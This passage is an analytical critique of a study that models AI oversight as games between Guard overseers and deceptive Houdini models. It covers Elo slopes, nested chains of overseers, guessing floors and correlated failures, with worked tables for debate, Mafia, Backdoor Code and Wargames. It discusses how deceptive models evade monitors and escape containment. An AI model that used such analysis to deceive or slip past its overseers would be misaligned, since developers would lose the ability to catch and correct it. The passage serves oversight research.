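New games with 2026 models would test the lines at higher scores, where they matter more. Gemini 4 Carbon's score is 150 points above the highest in the four-game study, so including it would extend the tested range by about half if the scores were comparable. Researchers would need to take every score from the same edition of the leaderboard and include several of the original 14 models in the new games. Those models would link the old game ratings to the new ones, and any changes in the gaps between their Arena scores would show how much the Arena scale had stretched.

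## From ratings to a probability that oversight succeeds

With a straight line for each role, researchers can estimate how often a Guard would beat a Houdini it hasn't played, even one more capable than any model tested. Engels and colleagues did this for systems 400 Arena points above their overseer and got success rates between 9.4% and 51.7%. The success rate depends on more than the size of the gap in general capability.

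### Two lines and the gap between them

A Guard with general Elo g_G has a game Elo of a_G + m_G·g_G, where a_G is the intercept of the Guards' line and m_G is its slope. A Houdini that is Δ points more capable has a game Elo of a_H + m_H·(g_G + Δ). Subtracting the Guard's rating from the Houdini's gives the game gap:

D = (a_H − a_G) + (m_H − m_G)·g_G + m_H·Δ

The usual Elo formula converts D into the Guard's chance of winning, which is below 50% when D is positive. When Δ is zero, D is the Houdini's lead over an equally capable Guard. The term m_H·Δ adds to that lead what the Houdini gains from being more capable than the Guard.

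Suppose the two lines cross at a general Elo of 1200, where a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched. The Guards' slope is 1.5 and the Houdinis' is 0.5. If a Guard at 1200 faces a Houdini at 1600, the Houdini's game Elo is 0.5 × 400 = 200 points above the Guard's, and the Guard wins 24% of the time. If both players then gain 200 points of general Elo, the general gap stays at 400, but the Guard gains 300 game points and the Houdini gains only 100, so the Guard now wins half the time.

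The last column exchanges the two slopes:

| Guard's general Elo | Houdini's general Elo | Success if the Guards' line is steeper | Success if the Houdinis' line is steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 1600 | 24% | 3% |
| 1400 | 1800 | 50% | 1% |

All four cases have a general gap of 400, so a success rate "at a gap of 400" is incomplete without the Guard's own score. The exception is when the two slopes are equal, because the term with g_G then disappears.

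### Which end of the gap moves

A general gap can widen because the Houdini improves or because someone picks a weaker Guard. As long as the Guard stays the same, Δ affects the game gap only through the Houdinis' slope. To see what happens when the Houdini stays the same, replace g_G with g_H − Δ, where g_H is the Houdini's general Elo:

D = (a_H − a_G) + (m_H − m_G)·g_H + m_G·Δ

Now Δ acts only through the Guards' slope.

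In the example with the steeper Guards' line, the effect of widening the gap from 400 points to 600 depends on which player's rating changes. If the Guard stays at 1200 and the Houdini improves to 1800, the Houdini's lead grows from 200 game points to 300, and the Guard's success falls from 24% to 15%. If the Houdini stays at 1600 and a Guard rated 1000 replaces the one rated 1200, the lead grows to 500 game points and success falls to 5%.

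A developer that has one trusted monitor and plans to train a stronger system needs to know the Houdinis' slope, while one that wants to save money by monitoring its current system with a cheaper model needs to know the Guards' slope. In debate, the Houdinis' line is flat, so the developer training a stronger system would expect no change in the probability that oversight succeeds, but the one switching to a cheaper monitor could expect a large change.

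### A chain of overseers

The published rates are for nested oversight, in which a Guard checks a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the target system. Engels and colleagues divide the general gap into equal steps and count the chain as successful only if the Guard wins at every step. They treat the steps as independent, so the probabilities multiply.

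If both slopes are 1, the general gap is 500 and the game gap is 300, a Houdini trails an equally capable Guard by 200 points in game rating. Each extra point of general capability raises the Houdini's game rating by one point.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Houdini's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
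| 2 | 250 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 167 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |

Shorter steps are easier to win, but each extra step is another chance to fail. Two steps work best here. To find the best number in general, Engels and colleagues keep adding steps until the chain's success rate starts to fall.

Splitting the capability gap into smaller steps can't help if the game favours Houdinis at equal capability. With slopes of 1, the Guard would lose more than half its games at every step, however small. In the simulations, a single step then appears to be best.

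The oversight model leaves out how a checked system becomes trustworthy. In the games, a Guard wins by catching a system that tried to deceive it. The next step in the chain uses an honest Guard as capable as that system, which is possible only if someone can correct a system after an overseer catches it.

### When a larger gap appears to help

Surprisingly, a larger general gap makes nested oversight easier in the simulations if the game gap stays the same. This is because keeping the game gap fixed while widening the general gap changes the game being played. With slopes of 1, a Houdini with a 500-point general lead and a 300-point game lead would trail by 200 game points at equal capability, while one that needs a 700-point general lead to reach the same game lead would trail by 400. The second game therefore favours the Guard more, and a chain of overseers can use that advantage at every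 step.

| | General gap | Game gap | Houdini's deficit at equal capability | Best chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 500 | 300 | 200 | 18.4%, in two steps |
| A game that favours Guards more | 700 | 300 | 400 | 38.0%, in four steps |
| The original game with a stronger Houdini | 700 | 500 | 200 | 9.2%, in three steps |

The last row applies to anyone who must oversee a stronger system under the same rules, so a larger general gap gives them no reason to feel safer.

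### The four published rates

Engels and colleagues report these success rates for nested oversight at a general gap of 400. The last column, calculated from the rating formula, gives the rating lead that would produce the same rate in a single game.

| Game | Success rate | Equivalent Houdini lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | 323 |
| Debate | 51.7% | −12 |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 382 |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 394 |

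Engels and colleagues attribute the lower rates at wider gaps to the target Houdini getting stronger, so the starting Guard appears to stay the same. They don't give this Guard's Arena score. Using the lines from the earlier example, with the Guards' line steeper, the single-step success rate would be 15% starting from the weakest model in the study (1103) and 47% starting from the strongest (1377).

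Each rate uses the number of steps that maximizes it. Engels and colleagues plot this number against the general gap but don't list it for each rate. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises as the gap widens, because the Guards' line is steeper than the Houdinis' and stronger Guards therefore have a bigger advantage. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps and one step is best at larger gaps, because Houdinis eventually overtake equally capable Guards.

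The result for debate follows almost entirely from the nearly flat Houdini line. If the line were exactly flat, the first debater in a chain would be as hard to judge as the last, so adding steps could only lower the success rate. One step would always be best, with the same success rate at any gap. The reported rise in the number of steps implies that the fitted line isn't exactly flat. Even so, the 51.7% probably depends more on how well the starting judge does in any debate than on the 400-point gap.

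The forum post and the paper differ on wider gaps. In the forum post, Engels and colleagues say that success quickly decays to zero after a gap of around 1,000 points. In the paper, the curve for debate levels off at about 50%, which they connect to the fact that a judge picking at random is right half the time. But the rating formula has no minimum success rate, so guessing can only keep the curve at that level indirectly. Weak judges that guess score about 50%, so the fit rates them equal to the debaters, and a flat line extends that result to stronger debaters.

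### How high the success rate would need to be

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will one day help estimate the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent system, which they call the Compton constant. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton. In an apocryphal story, he and his colleagues estimated that the chance of the first nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000.

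They also consider what happens if people must repeat the process at regular intervals τ and a single failure is permanent. With failure probability p each time, the probability of still being in control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The half-life of control is the time at which P(t) reaches one half. For each single-game failure rate, the next table gives the half-life as a number of repetitions and the game Elo lead a Guard would need to achieve that rate.

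| Probability of failure each time | Guard's lead | Half-life, in repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 48.3% (the debate rate) | 12 | 1 |
| 10% | 382 | 7 |
| 1% | 798 | 69 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 6,931 |

The last failure rate, 1 in 10,000, matches the American limit for core damage in a nuclear reactor, though that limit is per year. Researchers would need about 30,000 games without a failure to show directly, with 95% confidence, that a Guard fails no more often than that. An Elo fit could suggest a 1,600-point lead from far fewer games, but it would rely on the formula at a gap where almost nobody has tested it.

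### Gaps wider than any in the study

The strongest and weakest models in the four-game study are 274 Arena points apart, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. Only 8 of the 196 possible pairings match a Guard with a Houdini at least 200 points above it.

If the chain starts with the weakest model, the target has an Arena score of 1503, 126 points above the strongest model tested. If it starts with the strongest, the target is at 1777 and every step goes outside the tested range. Splitting the 400-point gap into two steps of 200 makes the gap in each match closer to those in the study, but the final Houdini is still more capable than any model that played.

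The spacing of the 14 Arena scores determines how fast the error in a fitted line grows. Suppose the true relationship is straight and individual ratings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 60 game points. The standard error of the fitted line is then:

| Arena score | Standard error of the line, in game points |
|---|---|
| 1227 (the average of the 14 models) | 16 |
| 1377 (the strongest model) | 35 |
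| 1503 | 59 |
| 1777 | 114 |

For a single game with a 10% success rate, an error of 59 points in the Houdini's rating gives a range of about 7% to 14%, and an error of 114 points gives 5% to 18%. The true uncertainty would be larger, because the Guard's rating has errors too. The published rates are therefore reported far too precisely, even in the optimistic case where the line really is straight.

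The relationship between leaderboard ratings and skill at deception or detection may not hold for future models. The companies in the study trained their models with the methods of the time, and a newer method could improve either skill without changing how people vote on the leaderboard. The fitted standard error doesn't account for this possibility.

### Lines that never level off

The Double ReLU curve can include plateaus, but Engels and colleagues calculate success rates by assuming that no rating levels off. An appendix covers cases where the starting Guard or the target Houdini is on a plateau. For example, if the starting Guard is already on its upper plateau, smarter successors would not be rated higher, so one step is best. These cases don't include a chain that starts on the rising part of the Guards' curve and reaches the plateau partway.

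That omission can matter a great deal. Return to the lines that cross at 1200, with slopes of 1.5 for Guards and 0.5 for Houdinis, and let a Guard at 1200 start a chain towards a Houdini at 2200. Checked directly, the target would lose only 5% of the time. The results for the best chain with equal steps depend on whether either line levels off at a general Elo of 1400:

| What levels off at 1400 | Best number of steps | Success rate |
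|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 19% |
| Guards only | 1 | 5% |
| Houdinis only | 1 | 36% |
| Both | 1 | 36% |

Without plateaus, a seven-step chain still succeeds 19% of the time when the target is 2,000 points above the starting Guard. From the fourth step on, Guards win more than 98% of their games because their ratings keep rising three times as fast as the Houdinis'. Almost all the risk comes from the early steps, where the Guards are weakest. Under this model, overseeing an enormously more capable system is therefore hardly more difficult than overseeing a moderately more capable one.

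This also makes the decay to zero in the forum post puzzling. If both lines are straight, the Guards' line is steeper, and the starting Guard is fixed, the success rate of nested oversight settles above zero. In Mafia and Wargames, that rate may be too low to distinguish from zero on a plot.

At a gap of 400, a plateau can change the success rate less, and the effect depends on which role levels off. If only the Houdinis level off at 1400, the success rate for a Guard at 1200 rises from 24% to 36%. If only the Guards level off there, the rate stays at 24%, because one step of oversight was already best.

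### Steps that succeed or fail together

Engels and colleagues ran single checks and multiplied the predicted probabilities, rather than testing a complete chain. They acknowledge that dependencies between real steps could compound errors or reduce them.

Each step in the two-step chain above succeeds 42.9% of the time, but the chance that both succeed also depends on how their outcomes are correlated. If the steps are independent, both succeed 18.4% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, the chain succeeds 42.9% of the time. If a success at one step always meant a failure at the other, the chain would never succeed.

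Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success would underestimate the chance that the whole chain succeeds if some conditions made oversight easy or hard throughout, because the steps could then succeed or fail together. For instance, a company might have an unusually good way of inspecting code that works equally well for every model in the chain. Multiplying would overestimate the chance of success if small mistakes accumulated. The first Guard might approve a model that is honest but slightly worse at spotting certain tricks, which would make the next step harder.

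A real chain would probably use successive models from one company, trained on much of the same data, while most pairings in the four-game study match models from different companies or generations. Models that similar could share blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call on researchers to report and correct for similarity when one model oversees another. If a shared blind spot lowered the Guard's rating by 50 game points at each step, the two-step success rate would drop from 18.4% to 13.0%, even if the steps were independent.

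Researchers could use existing models to test whether the success probabilities of successive checks can be multiplied. They would choose three models about 100 Arena points apart, have the weakest check the middle one and the middle one check the strongest in linked tasks, and count how often both checks succeed. For example, the middle model might write a monitoring program that the weakest model inspects, and then use that program to inspect the strongest model's work. A fault the weakest model missed would carry over into the second check, as it would in a real chain of oversight.

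### A judge that guesses

A success rate of 51.7% in debate is close to no oversight at all, because guessing alone would score 50%. If the rate came from a single debate, a judge could match it by knowing the answer to 3.4% of the questions and guessing the rest. Debate has by far the highest of the four rates, but most of its lead could come from the judge having only two answers to choose from.

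A guessing floor corrects the formula:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + 10^(D / 400))

where c is the success rate from guessing. Exam designers use the same correction for multiple-choice questions. With c = 0.5, an overseer that trails by 400 points succeeds 55% of the time instead of 9%.

It would be a mistake to put existing ratings into this formula, because the original fit used the version without a floor. A judge that is right 64% of the time leads its debater by 100 points under the usual formula. With the floor, it trails by 164:

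| Judge's accuracy | Judge's lead without a floor | Judge's lead with a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | −552 |
| 55% | 35 | −382 |
| 64% | 100 | −164 |
| 75% | 191 | 0 |
| 90% | 382 | 241 |

Between the first and last rows, the judge gains 368 points without a floor and 793 with one. Refitting with a floor could therefore make the Guards' line in debate more than twice as steep. It could also change the line's shape, because the floor increases rating differences most near chance. This would change predictions for judges and debaters outside the tested range, even if both versions fit the original debates about equally well.

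Guessing can also beat the published rates in other games. In Mafia, as calculated earlier, villagers who vote at random win 47% of six-player games, the size used in the four-game study. The published success rate is 13.5%. In Backdoor Code, a Guard that tossed a coin for each verdict would catch half the working faults and also win whenever Houdini failed to produce one. The published rate is 10.0%. At a 400-point gap, the straight lines therefore predict that nested oversight does much worse in both games than a single Guard that ignores the evidence.

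Such a prediction could be right, because an overseer that listens to a deceiver can do worse than one that guesses. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, a weak judge chose the right answer in only about a third of debates on the hardest questions. The success rate from guessing is therefore a minimum only for an overseer that guesses when it can't follow the evidence. Someone running Mafia or Backdoor Code could impose that rule, though, and the overseer would beat the published rates without any skill at detection.

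That would be useless in practice, because random verdicts in Backdoor Code would reject half of all harmless programs. The game's scoring doesn't penalize these rejections. There is no simple calculation for Wargames, because the narrator decides whether a random set of security measures would contain the AI.

### Which assumptions matter most

The effects are easiest to compare in one example. The Guard is at 1200 and the general gap is 400. The slopes are still 1.5 and 0.5, and the lines still cross at 1200, so the original success rate is 24%.

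| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessing succeeds half the time | At least 50% |
| The starting Guard is at 1103, or at 1377 | 15%, or 47% |
| Above 1377, the Houdinis' slope doubles, or falls to zero | 14%, or 38% |
| The chain has two steps that always succeed or fail together | 36% |
| The game gap is 50 points larger, or smaller | 19%, or 30% |

The guessing floor comes first because it rules out low success rates. In debate, it barely changes the 51.7% success rate, but it means that rate is almost no evidence of oversight. In Mafia and Backdoor Code, it could make the published rates several times higher if Guards resorted to guessing.

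The starting Guard's score comes next, although its effect varies by game. It matters most where the two roles' slopes are far apart, whichever is steeper, and would not matter if the lines were parallel. This is also the easiest problem to fix, since publishing the starting score and the fitted lines would let readers recalculate the rates themselves.

The shape of the lines outside the data has a similar effect at 400 points and a larger one at wider gaps, where the rate ranged from 5% to 36% in the example with plateaus. Reanalyzing the 2025 games cannot settle which shape is right. Dependence between steps matters less at 400 points because a chain of one or two steps has few results to multiply. Sampling errors would usually shift the rate less than any of these factors, unless the game had very few distinct questions.

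Engels and colleagues name two further limitations whose effects nobody can calculate from the games. Arena scores measure general capability imperfectly, and the Houdinis deceived because a prompt told them to. Training models to deceive over time would be more realistic, but the researchers could not fine-tune many of the models because they were proprietary. If such training added 100 game points to every Houdini's rating, the 24% in the example would fall to 15%.
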